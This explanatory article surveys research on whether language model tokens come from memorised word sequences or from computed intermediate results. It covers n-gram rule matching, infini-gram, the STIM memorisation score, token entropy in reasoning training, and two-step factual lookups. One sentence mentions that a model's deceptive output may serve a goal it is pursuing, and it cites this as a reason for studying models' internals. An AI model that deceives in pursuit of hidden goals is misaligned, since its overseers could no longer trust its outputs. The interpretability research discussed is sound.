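# Separating rote phrase completion from deliberate computation in language model outputs

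## What is the difference between completing a phrase and working out an answer?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which write each reply one small piece at a time. Some pieces complete a familiar phrase, such as "time" after "once upon a". Others give the result of a sum or the name of a capital city, and readers tend to assume that the model had to work those out. Researchers have tried to establish whether the model really produces the two kinds of piece differently, and how to measure the difference.

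### How a model writes

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common English words are mostly single tokens, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. In the textbook's example, the token after "So long and thanks for" has a 0.44 probability of being "all", 0.33 of being "the" and 0.15 of being "your". The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The model uses this same loop to answer questions and follow instructions.

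A neural network, which is a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units, turns the input text into the output distribution. Training sets the network's weights, which stay fixed while the model writes. The activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular text, so they differ from text to text.

Most current language models are transformers, a design that stacks the arithmetic in layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describe the activations as a running total to which every layer adds. Each token starts as a list of numbers, and layer ℓ adds two contributions to the list h that it receives:

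h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so the list of numbers at the last word can include information from a name fifty words earlier. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and often retrieves facts. After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final position into the next-token distribution. Because each layer reads what the earlier ones added, a model can find one piece of information and use it to find another before it writes a token.

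An older technique has no such room. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the next token from counts of such sequences in a body of text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, work with 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant information system in Berkeley. "Want" occurs 927 times there, and "to" comes next 608 times, so a model that looks one word back gives:

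P(to | want) = count(want to) / count(want) = 608 / 927 ≈ 0.66

An n-gram model predicts the next word by finding a row in a table of word counts and dividing. Looking further back lets it use more of the context, but it soon runs out of data because most long sentences have never occurred before. N-gram models are a useful baseline because whatever they predict correctly can be predicted without any intermediate result.

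Large models can also write out intermediate results in a chain of thought, which is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts that in 2022 researchers found models did better on simple logic and maths problems when the prompt contained worked examples or just told the model to "think step by step". Since OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, developers have trained models to write these chains without being asked. The training uses problems with checkable answers, many of them from mathematics, and makes correct responses more likely. Every token is fed back into the model, so the chain becomes part of the input for everything the model writes after it.

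### Two ends of a range

Rote completion means producing a token from a familiar or memorised word sequence, without needing an intermediate result. Deliberate computation means producing a token that causally depends on intermediate results, which the model may hold in its activations or in text it has already written. "Deliberate" does not imply consciousness here. An intermediate result can be present without affecting the token, so the test for causal dependence is whether changing the result would change the token.

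*BOW* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about the next word, describes using a model to select only training words that call for reasoning, with two examples as a guide. "Of" after "a pair" calls for none, because English grammar makes it highly likely. "Socks" after "a pair of" calls for some, because "jeans" or "gloves" could also come next, and presumably the rest of the passage has to settle the choice. The selection is based on how hard a word looks to predict, so it doesn't show what a model actually does when it writes "socks".

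A standard transformer uses every layer to produce even a predictable word like "of", so completing a phrase by rote also takes a lot of arithmetic. When a model works out an answer, the arithmetic produces an intermediate result that the output depends on. The difference is one of degree, because a token can depend partly on a memorised sequence and partly on a result the model has just worked out. It is disputed whether any output is entirely worked out. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) sets out one view, that language models only match statistical patterns.

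Experiments show a mixture of recall and computation. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) changed the numbers in problems and had models answer without writing any new reasoning. In roughly 30% of cases, the models still gave the answer to the original problem. The share fell when the models could reason in writing, to below 20% in most languages for a model with 32 billion parameters. The paper concludes that the models mostly recompute their answers. The old answers are good evidence of recall, but the remaining cases are weaker evidence of computation, because a model that avoids the old answer may still have got the new one wrong. Rewording the problems reduced accuracy less. Given ten attempts, the models typically still found the right answer to more than 70% of the reworded problems. That counts against memory for exact wording, though a model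 could also remember a well-known problem by its gist.

### Three separate questions

Disputes about whether a model "really" reasons tend to run three questions together:

1. Can text statistics predict the token?
2. What computation produced it?
3. Does it affect later tokens or the answer?

Anyone with a large enough body of text can check whether word counts predict a continuation without examining the model, and the same check works on a sentence that a person wrote. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) matches the predictions of transformers to rules built from n-gram counts, and stresses that such a match describes a prediction without explaining it. A model might well compute an answer that is also common in print, such as "four" after "two plus two is". A continuation can also be hard to predict from counts without having to be worked out. After "the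 stranger's name was", hundreds of names could follow, and the model can pick one at random.

To find out what computation produced a token, researchers have to look at activations or intervene by changing an activation, a component or a piece of text and seeing whether the output changes.

A token's effect on later text is separate from how predictable it is and whether the model had to work it out. New York University researchers found in 2024 that strings of dots, which are highly predictable, could work in place of a readable chain of thought, according to Quanta Magazine. Conversely, a model might work out a subtotal, write it down, and then produce a final answer that does not depend on it.

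### One example, token by token

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model writes, "Let me think step by step. Dallas is in Texas, so the capital is Austin." For simplicity, we treat each word as one token.

"Let me think" could continue in several ways, and "about" is an obvious alternative to "step". After "think step", hardly anything but "by" fits, and after "step by" the next word is nearly always "step". A table of three-word sequences would predict both words correctly, so "by step" is a very clear case of completing a phrase. It is harder to say whether "think step by step" affects the answer. Models in 2022 gave better answers when a user wrote it as an instruction. To learn whether it helps when the model writes it, a researcher would have to delete it and run the model again from that point.

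"Dallas" is different because it comes from the question, not from the words "step by step". *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) separates memorised influences on a token by whether they come from the words just before it, the model's earlier output, or the prompt. In those terms, "by" depends on the words just before it, while "Dallas" depends on the prompt. A short n-gram table would fail to predict "Dallas", even though the model only has to copy it.

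"Is in" is ordinary grammar. "Texas" states a fact, but "Dallas is in Texas" is a familiar sequence and a single learned link is enough to produce "Texas", so the token is near the rote end. It may still be the most important word in the reply, because it is the intermediate result needed to work out the last word.

The words "so the capital is" take their subject from the question and otherwise follow routine patterns. "So" presents what follows as a conclusion, but it would read the same if the model had arrived at "Austin" in some other way.

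A model can also get to Austin without using Texas. Dallas, Austin and the word "capital" appear together in many documents about Texas, and training may have linked Dallas directly to Austin. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) call this a shortcut in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*. A cruder shortcut is to guess a name that often follows "the capital is", regardless of the city mentioned in the prompt.

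The alternative is a two-step lookup, which Yang and colleagues write as the composition of two facts. If r₁ gives the state of a city and r₂ the capital of a state, then

r₁(Dallas) = Texas, r₂(Texas) = Austin, so r₂(r₁(Dallas)) = Austin

A model can do this silently, holding "Texas" in its activations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found such a lookup running alongside a shortcut in one Anthropic model, on a prompt that never mentioned Texas. In the present example, the model has already written "Texas", so it can also read the word back as input and do only the second lookup. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) hypothesizes that writing the middle step helps because the form in which a network holds "Texas" as an output may be unsuitable as the starting point for another lookup, a problem that writing the word removes.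 Both versions count as deliberate computation, because "Austin" depends on "Texas" either way.

Correct answers alone are poor evidence for the lookup. Yang and colleagues found that shortcuts could have answered 85% of the questions in an earlier test set. They built a new set of 7,232 questions, excluding any whose starting name and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents, and required models to answer without writing the middle step. When the best models of 2024 knew both separate facts, they combined them about 80% of the time if the middle step was a country, but about 5% of the time if it was a year. Those models are now old, but the gap shows the risk of generalising from one example, since a model that silently combines facts about countries may fail to do so with dates.

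### The same token from different mechanisms

The reply alone does not show how the model produced "Austin", because the shortcut and the lookup give the same word. More examples of the same sort do not help much, since both mechanisms also give "Sacramento" for Oakland. A useful test must make the two mechanisms give different answers. One could change "Texas" to "California" in the model's own sentence and let it continue. If it now writes "Sacramento", the last token depends on the written word. If it still writes "Austin", the answer came from somewhere else, though the test would not show whether that was a direct association or a silent lookup.

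The central difficulty in telling rote completion from deliberate computation is that both can produce the same output. This applies to whole systems as well as single tokens. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways, one using features that generalise and the other using brittle shortcuts. Philosophers and cognitive scientists call this principle multiple realizability. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) applies it to comparisons between models and people, where similar answers do not establish similar processes. The difference matters in practice when inputs are unfamiliar. For example, a shortcut that passes every test on well-known cities can fail on a town that few documents mention.

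A chain of thought can look sound even if the answer didn't come from the steps in it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust these systems. Intent is hard to judge for a similar reason, since a deceptive sentence may serve a goal that the model is pursuing or may complete a pattern from its training text. Barez and colleagues therefore list intents that don't show in outputs among the cases that most need analysis of a model's internal workings.

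## How many of a model's predictions can be reproduced by counting word sequences?

On simple children's stories, a table of word counts picks the same next token as a small transformer a little over half the time. Larger published figures, including 79% and 98%, come from different measurements, and none of them is the share of tokens that a model completes by rote.

### Predicting from a table of counts

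Suppose that a corpus, the body of text from which an n-gram model takes its counts, consists of nine short sentences:

| Sentence | Times it occurs |
|---|---|
| The dog ate the bone | 2 |
| The dog hid the bone | 1 |
| The dog slept | 1 |
| The cat ate the fish | 2 |
| The girl ate the cake | 3 |

To predict the word after "the dog ate the", the model can look up the last three words. "Dog ate the" occurs twice, and "bone" follows both times:

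P(bone | dog ate the) = 2 / 2 = 1

When a sequence never occurs in the corpus, the usual remedy is backing off, which *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) defines as dropping the oldest word of the context, again and again if necessary, until the remaining words do occur. After "the dog quickly ate the", the model finds no sequence containing "quickly", so it backs off to "ate the". This occurs seven times, three times before "cake" and twice each before "bone" and "fish":

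P(cake | ate the) = 3 / 7 ≈ 0.43

The model predicts "cake" because it has dropped the word "dog" from its context. It does even worse after "the dog stole the". "Stole" is not in the corpus, so the model can use only the final "the". "Dog" follows "the" most often, in 4 cases out of 17, so the model writes "the dog stole the dog". Most people would guess "bone" in both sentences. The corpus contains the information for that guess, but a model that can only shorten its context from the left cannot use it.

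### Rules that skip words

Nguyen used a more flexible kind of lookup. A rule does one of three things with each of the last few tokens: it keeps the token, drops it, or ignores what it is by putting a wildcard in its place, which matches any token. The rule then counts what follows the resulting pattern:

R(next token) = count(pattern, then that token) / count(pattern, then any token)

Dropping "quickly" from "dog quickly ate the" leaves "dog ate the", which predicts "bone". Replacing "stole" with a wildcard in "dog stole the" gives "dog * the", which matches "dog ate the" twice and "dog hid the" once, and "bone" follows all three times. Nguyen modelled the three operations loosely on attention, which lets a transformer use some earlier tokens and ignore others. With up to seven tokens of context, there are 378 distinct rules.

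The main experiment used a transformer with 160 million parameters, which are its adjustable weights. Nguyen trained it on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories that another language model had written, and then ran it on 100 stories from outside the training set, about 22,000 tokens in all. At every token, Nguyen compared the transformer's next-token distribution with the distribution from each rule and selected the closest rule. The distance between two distributions p and q is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities:

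d(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no possible token in common. Suppose a transformer gives "bone" a probability of 0.8 and "fish" 0.2 after "the dog quickly ate the". The rule "dog ate the" gives "bone" a probability of 1, so its distance from the transformer's prediction is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The rule "ate the" has a distance of about 0.51, so Nguyen's method would select "dog ate the". The transformer and this rule both have "bone" as their top choice, so the token would count as an agreement.

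The table shows the percentage of tokens on which the top choices agreed. A suffix rule uses the last few tokens unchanged, as an ordinary n-gram model does.

| Method | 1 token of context | Up to 3 | Up to 5 | Up to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain backoff | 30.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 56.7 |
| Closest suffix rule | 30.0 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| Closest rule that keeps or drops tokens | 30.0 | 53.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
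| Closest of all rules, with wildcards | 30.0 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 78.0 |

Nguyen also tried measuring distance as the largest difference in probability for any single token, which raised the 78.0% to 79%. On Wikipedia articles, a transformer with 1.4 billion parameters agreed with the closest rule on 68% of tokens and with plain backoff on 44%.

### Why the figure is not "79% rote"

Nguyen's method selects a rule after seeing the transformer's prediction. The first two rows of the table show the effect, since both use the same counts and the same kind of n-gram. Backoff always uses the longest context it can find, while the suffix method tries every length and keeps the one whose prediction is closest to the transformer's. The rise from 56.7% to 65.6% therefore comes entirely from choosing the length afterwards. Drops and wildcards add new patterns as well as more chances to find a match, and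 the figures don't separate these two effects.

A large enough set of rules would always include one that matches the model's top choice. Nguyen gives the extreme case of one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each predicting its own token with certainty. To show that the real rules do better than this, Nguyen also reports the distance between the model's distribution and that of the closest rule. The average distance fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, so the rules that used more context came closer to the whole distribution, not just its top choice. A distance of 0.27 still means that over a quarter of the probability would have to move to other tokens to make the two distributions the same.

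According to Nguyen, a match explains a prediction, rather than just describing it, only if one can tell in advance which rule will fit. Plain backoff is the only method in the table that predicts without using the transformer, so its results, 57% for the stories and 44% for Wikipedia, are better estimates of what counting alone can reproduce.

In all these cases, a rule can match the transformer's prediction without describing how the transformer made it. In one test story, the transformer's top choice for the next token after "Roxy loved to" was "play", though the story's actual next word was "climb". The closest rule also predicted "play", using a pattern made up of a full stop, a wildcard in place of "Roxy", and the words "loved to". The transformer may have learned something very like that pattern, or it could have reached the same word by using what earlier sentences said about Roxy.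 Nguyen treated the transformer as a black box, so the study has no evidence from activations or interventions to distinguish these explanations.

It would also be wrong to call the other 21% deliberate computation. In another experiment, Nguyen trained the same model five times on the same stories in different orders. N-gram rules tended to fit well wherever the five versions made similar predictions, even in rare contexts. Where the versions disagreed, no fixed rule could fit them all, and Nguyen suggests treating those predictions as noise.

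The results also come from small models and mostly from very simple text. Agreement hardly changed between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but Nguyen thinks the best models clearly go well beyond such rules. The paper's example is a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

### How much human writing can counts predict?

Seven tokens is a short context, and *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removes the limit by using the longest preceding sequence that has a match in the corpus. Storing every count in advance would be impractical, since a table of five-token sequences alone would take up 28 terabytes for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. The software instead lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. This places all occurrences of a sequence next to each other, so the software can count them by finding the first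 and the last. The largest version covers 5 trillion tokens.

This model predicted 47% of next tokens correctly, compared with 29% for a model limited to five-token sequences. The test used a smaller corpus of 360 billion tokens, from which the researchers had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents. Accuracy exceeded 75% when at least the last 15 tokens had appeared in the corpus as a sequence. The model was good at finishing long words such as "hippopotamus", common phrases such as "born in" and names such as "Trinity College". It was poor at predicting the first token of a name, which depends on the person or place the text is about.

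The 47% figure measures how often infini-gram's predictions match text that people wrote. The test did not involve a transformer, so the figure is not comparable with Nguyen's. It also does not imply that a transformer produces 47% of its tokens by lookup, because a system that reproduced the test documents perfectly would agree with infini-gram on exactly 47% of tokens, however it worked internally.

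In a separate test, Liu and colleagues had transformers continue real documents after their first 50 tokens. The largest transformer was the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Infini-gram predicted the tokens in these continuations correctly about as often as those in human text, as one would expect with any good imitation of human writing. It also correctly predicted more than 20% of the human-text tokens to which Llama 2 gave very low probabilities, which suggests that the two kinds of model work differently. If Llama 2 had been doing the same lookup, it should have given those tokens higher probabilities.

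### What 98% of the variance means

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, followed models through training. They analysed 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and some used designs other than the transformer. Each checkpoint assigned a probability to words in ordinary sentences from the web, none of which occurred in the training data. The researchers then fitted a formula that estimates this probability from three simpler quantities:

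log P(word) ≈ a + b₁ · log frequency + b₂ · log 5-gram probability + b₃ · similarity

Frequency is how common the word is overall. The 5-gram probability comes from the four preceding words, with backing off. Similarity is how close the word's meaning is to those of the words before it, according to a separate set of word vectors. The weights a and b are chosen to give the best fit.

The measure of fit is R², the share of variance explained. It is 1 if the formula gives every log probability exactly, and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average. R² peaked at between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model, early in training, when word frequency had its strongest effect on the predictions. It then dropped sharply as the models began to follow longer sequences, but stayed at 0.5 or above even for the largest models.

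The 98% thus describes a model that has barely begun to learn. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) reports that the predictions of the Pythia models, a family built for research, most resemble predictions based on counts of two- and three-word sequences after about 2 billion of their 300 billion training tokens. According to Michaelov and colleagues, models seem to start doing well on standard tests only after this stage.

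Explained variance measures how well the formula accounts for differences in probability across all the words in the test, so an R² of 0.5 does not mean that half the tokens are rote. Many of those differences are between common and rare words, and the formula can capture them without predicting which word comes next in a particular sentence. Suppose that, in a sentence about the capital of Texas, the formula gives "Houston" 0.3 and "Austin" 0.2, while the model gives "Houston" 0.2 and "Austin" 0.3. These discrepancies are small on a logarithmic scale that extends to one in a million and beyond, so they would barely lower R², but they change which city ranks first. An intermediate result could therefore produce the model's correct answer while having almost no effect on the explained variance.

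Similarity of meaning is not a word count, so even the part the formula explains is not all n-gram prediction. The formula also finds only correlations. Some may well reflect a real mechanism, since other researchers have found parts of the Pythia networks that predict a token from the one before it, but R² does not measure how many tokens depend on those parts.

### Larger and post-trained models

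All of these figures come from base models, which have only learned to continue text. Chatbots get further training, called post-training, to follow instructions and often to reason in writing. No study published in 2026 appears to repeat Nguyen's count, which used a small model, on a large or post-trained one. One obstacle is that such a count needs the model's complete training data, which most developers do not release. Several recent studies address closely related questions.

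*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) tested Pythia models on 3,085 short sentence openings, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". It compared the models' rankings of possible next words with rankings based on counts of five-word sequences in Wikipedia. The correlation was 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion, so the larger model, though still small by current standards, behaved less like the counts. Nguyen saw little change with size, but over a narrower range and with a method that could choose a new rule for each token. A single fixed score, as in Jacobs and Grobol's test, is less likely to miss a growing difference.

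Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, examined a larger base model, OLMo 3, which has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens of public data. They measured the longest passage in each output that also appeared word for word in the training data. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, the longest match averaged 13 to 18 tokens across OLMo 3 and two smaller models, in outputs of up to 256 tokens. Some of this overlap is chance, since the prompts themselves contained matches of 6.5 to 8 tokens on average, even though the researchers had checked that none appeared in the training data as a whole sentence.

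The amount of copying also depended heavily on the prompt. Without any prompt, 41% of OLMo 3's outputs contained a match of at least 50 tokens, and most of the long matches the researchers inspected were code or coding exercises. The share was below 1% for every model when the prompts were everyday sentences. Even one model therefore has no single rate of copying. Barmina and colleagues also warn against extending their results to post-trained models without testing those models.

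Post-training may make a model's answers less similar to its training text. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compared correct answers from base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and found that the tuned versions' answers were less similar in meaning to the pretraining text. However, the models were very small, and similarity in meaning is a looser measure than a word-for-word match.

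A word-for-word match in a post-trained model can be just as hard to interpret. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that searches the 4.6 trillion training tokens of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. In one example, the model correctly solves a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. One step works out how many ways there are to choose 4 things from 10:

10! / (4! × 6!) = 210

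The same calculation appears word for word in the post-training data. The model may have recalled the line, or it may have calculated the result and written it in the standard notation. Liu, Blanton and colleagues caution against treating the documents their tool finds as causes of the output.

Speculative decoding, a technique for making models faster, can test n-gram predictions against a model's output. A fast, simple program guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, keeping the guesses up to the first one it rejects. *Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured this with n-gram guesses for Qwen-3-8B-Thinking, a model trained to reason in writing. Each check produced roughly 1.6 to 3.7 tokens in short outputs and 2.7 to 5 in the longest ones, where the reasoning became repetitive. These numbers can't be converted into a percentage of routine tokens, because they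 measure speed and depend on how many tokens the program guesses at a time. A repeated phrase may also be predictable from the model's own earlier sentences without being common in its training data. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) took n-gram counts from separate bodies of text, and Qwen and Llama models accepted far fewer of those guesses than guesses from small neural networks.

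### Tasks where familiar patterns give the wrong answer

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to separate lookup from computation by finding tasks in which the two produce different words. "Stochastic parrot" is a critical term from 2021 for a system that strings words together from statistics without regard to meaning. The researchers described invented languages with unusual rules and asked models to use them, without giving examples of correct output. Following familiar word patterns would often have led to a wrong answer.

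The researchers ran each task 50 times on each of five set-ups, including GPT-4o, a base version of Llama, and a Qwen model with and without written reasoning. In the three groups of tasks analysed so far, each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Results varied widely between models, and many answers were wrong.

A correct answer that familiar patterns make unlikely suggests that the output depended on the content of the instructions. It is better evidence than a mismatch with an n-gram table, because noise could also cause a mismatch but would rarely produce an entire correct translation. Zimmerman and colleagues present this as proof that such cases exist, and leave open how the models represent the rules internally.

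## Which words in a written chain of reasoning are routine?

Average rates of n-gram agreement don't show which words in a particular chain of thought are routine, but researchers have also scored individual tokens in two ways. The STIM method compares a model's probabilities with counts from its training data, and entropy measures how uncertain the model was at each position. STIM scores help locate errors but don't prove that the model recalled anything. Low entropy is a poor sign of rote completion, because a model can be as certain of a sum it has worked out as of a stock phrase.

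### Comparing a token with the training data

STIM, short for Source-aware Token-level Identification of Memorization, comes from *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*. It tests whether the tokens that a model finds likely at some position are also the ones that most often go with that context in the training data. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the 20 tokens to which the model gave the highest probabilities.
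2. Look up how often each of them occurs with the context in the training corpus.
3. Rank the 20 by probability and again by count, and measure how well the rankings agree.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. When there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of candidates and d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. Suppose there are only four candidates to follow the word "appearing", and the model ranks them 5, 4, 6, 3, while the counts rank them 5, 4, 3, 6. Two of the candidates differ by one place, so Σ d² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

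STIM makes this comparison for three kinds of context. For the local score, it finds the longest run of text just before the token that also precedes that token somewhere in the corpus, and counts how often each candidate follows it. For the long-range score, it picks the five prompt tokens that most influenced the choice and counts how often each candidate occurs with them. For the mid-range score, it does the same with five tokens from the model's answer, taken from the shortest stretch after which the model still writes the same token without seeing the prompt.

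In one test, the model had to count how often the fruit name "pitanga" occurred in a list. It went through the list item by item, then wrongly wrote that the word was "appearing 5 times". The "5" had a local score of 0.81, a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03. "Appearing 5" is common in the corpus, and the model's ranking of the candidates closely matched how common each was after the same words. The researchers conclude that familiar phrasing influenced the model more than counting did. The model then gave exactly five positions for the word, so the wrong count may also have affected that answer.

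The long-range score of 0.03 means that memorised associations with words in the prompt do not explain the ranking. The model may still have used the list. A model that had counted the fruit properly could also have a low score, since the right number depends on this particular list and not on which numbers usually occur near "pitanga".

### Where the errors come from

The researchers applied STIM to OLMo 2 13B Instruct, an open model with 13 billion parameters. The model wrote out its reasoning on four tasks: school maths problems, bare calculations taken from those problems, counting fruit, and capitalising book titles. Each task had a common version and a rare one. For example, the rare maths problems used longer numbers, decimals or binary, and the rare title task required capitalising only the last word.

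Accuracy on the maths problems fell from 82.0% in the common version to 25.6% in the rare one. One would expect this fall from a model that relies on familiar material, but binary arithmetic and long numbers are also harder, so the comparison does not separate rarity from difficulty. On the title task, the model capitalised 87.5% of ordinary titles correctly when it answered directly, but only 26.7% when it wrote out its steps. Writing a chain of thought apparently disrupted something the model could do by recall.

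The researchers sampled 200 wrong answers for each task and version. They used an automatic grader to find the first faulty step in each answer and GPT-4o to mark the wrong tokens in that step. In the common maths problems, the local score was the highest of the three for 67% of the wrong tokens, the largest share for any task. The share fell to 47% in the rare maths problems. For a smaller OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters, it was 57% in the common problems.

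STIM assigns every token to the source with the highest score, so a token with scores of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02 counts as local even though all three are weak. The 67% therefore shouldn't be read as the share of errors that memorisation caused. It also covers only wrong tokens. In the common versions, correct steps had higher memorisation scores than wrong ones, while in the rare versions the wrong steps scored higher. Familiar sequences seem to help when a problem resembles the training data and to mislead when it doesn't.

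The researchers also checked whether the scores could locate an error. In the faulty steps of maths problems, the token with the highest score was wrong 45.5% of the time, compared with 15.8% for a token picked at random. Across all four tasks, the figures were 31.2% and 14.2%. The scores therefore help to locate errors, but this evidence is correlational. Small numbers are common in print and are also plausible counts of fruit, so "5" might score highly even if the model had tried to count. An intervention, such as replacing "appearing" with a rarer word to see whether the number changes, would give stronger evidence.

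STIM also needs a searchable copy of the training data, so outsiders cannot calculate a STIM score for most models in everyday use. The researchers knew of only two model families with such a copy, OLMo and Pythia, and Pythia solved fewer than 5% of the school maths problems.

### Measuring uncertainty instead

Entropy is much easier to obtain, because it needs only the model's own probabilities. It measures how spread out the next-token distribution is:

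H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible token. With two possible tokens, for example:

- probabilities 0.999 and 0.001: H = −(0.999 ln 0.999 + 0.001 ln 0.001) ≈ 0.008
- probabilities 0.5 and 0.5: H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) ≈ 0.693

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while reasoning about problems from the AIME mathematics competition. It found that 50.64% of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, meaning that the model gave nearly all the probability to one token. A fifth exceeded 0.672, roughly the entropy of a coin toss. These figures depend on the model and the text, since post-training lowers entropy on a model's own writing. Entropy also differs from n-gram agreement, because a model can give a probability near 1 to a token that n-gram counts would not predict.

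The researchers then averaged the entropy of each frequent token across its occurrences. The tokens with the lowest averages were mainly word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions. Words that link steps or introduce assumptions, such as "wait", "however", "thus", "since" and "suppose", had the highest averages. Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because they think the reasoning can branch there, while the tokens in between continue in a direction already chosen.

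They tested this by changing the temperature, a setting that makes the token probabilities more even when raised and less even when lowered. Lowering it only at the uncertain tokens reduced accuracy more than lowering it only at the other tokens. Raising it at the uncertain tokens gave much better results than raising it at the others, which could make the model write nonsense. This shows that variety is less harmful at some positions than at others, but not why. A random change would spoil both a word ending and a correct digit, even though the model may have recalled the ending and calculated the digit.

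### Training on the uncertain fifth

The best-known evidence for forking tokens comes from an experiment with reinforcement learning, the training on problems with checkable answers described earlier. Normally, every token of a solution contributes to the change in the weights, which makes right solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely. Wang and colleagues used only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table shows average accuracy in percent on six sets of maths problems.

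| Qwen3 base model | Trained on all tokens | Trained on the uncertain fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| 14 billion | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| 32 billion | 66.6 | 70.7 |

On the 2025 AIME problems, the largest model improved from 45.6% to 56.7%. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on only the other four-fifths of the tokens made it substantially worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that nearly all the benefit of this kind of training comes from the uncertain tokens.

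That may be true without the remaining tokens being rote. Before a network produces probabilities, it gives every possible token a raw score. If p is the probability of the token the model wrote, a small increase in that token's score z changes the logarithm of p at a rate of

d(ln p)/dz = 1 − p

The rate is 0.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5, but 0.001 for a token with a probability of 0.999. A token the model is already certain of therefore has little effect on training, however the model produced it. A correctly calculated digit with a probability of 0.999 contributes as little as "by" after "think step". The experiment identifies where a model still has something to learn, but doesn't show where it computes.

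*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) gives a similar explanation for the method's success, based on the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change that training makes to the weights. Tokens with probabilities below 0.2 produced a gradient about four times as large as that of all tokens together, which is possible because the contributions of different tokens partly cancel. Such large updates can make training unstable. According to the paper, selecting tokens by entropy works because it favours informative tokens from flatter distributions, where updates are more stable. This explanation does not require the selected tokens to be turning points in an argument.

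The benefit may also not depend on choosing uncertain tokens. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a control in which the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned from a random fifth of its tokens. It averaged 33.7% on four sets of maths problems, compared with 34.4% when it learned from all tokens or from only the high-entropy ones. These differences are within the variation between runs. A random fifth still includes some uncertain tokens, so they may still be necessary, but selecting them gave no clear advantage at this size. Wang and colleagues had also found hardly any gain at this size, so the control does not test their results for larger models.

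Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reran the method on the 14-billion-parameter model in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*. When each update used only text that the current version of the model had just written, training on the uncertain fifth of tokens gave an average accuracy of 57.5%, and training on all tokens gave 57.4%. When training reused text from slightly older versions, the uncertain fifth gave 55.9% and all tokens gave 51.1%. But a method that changed the limits on updates without selecting tokens by entropy reached 56.2%. The set-up differed from the original in several ways, including shorter answers, but the results suggest that much of the gain depends on the training recipe.

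### Do uncertain words mark decisions?

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning phrases directly. They collected sequences of three to five tokens from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. These included phrases such as "let's try a different approach". They counted every token in such a phrase as a planning token. Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but under 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. The other high-entropy tokens often reflected a choice of wording or a variation in the calculation that didn't change the overall plan.

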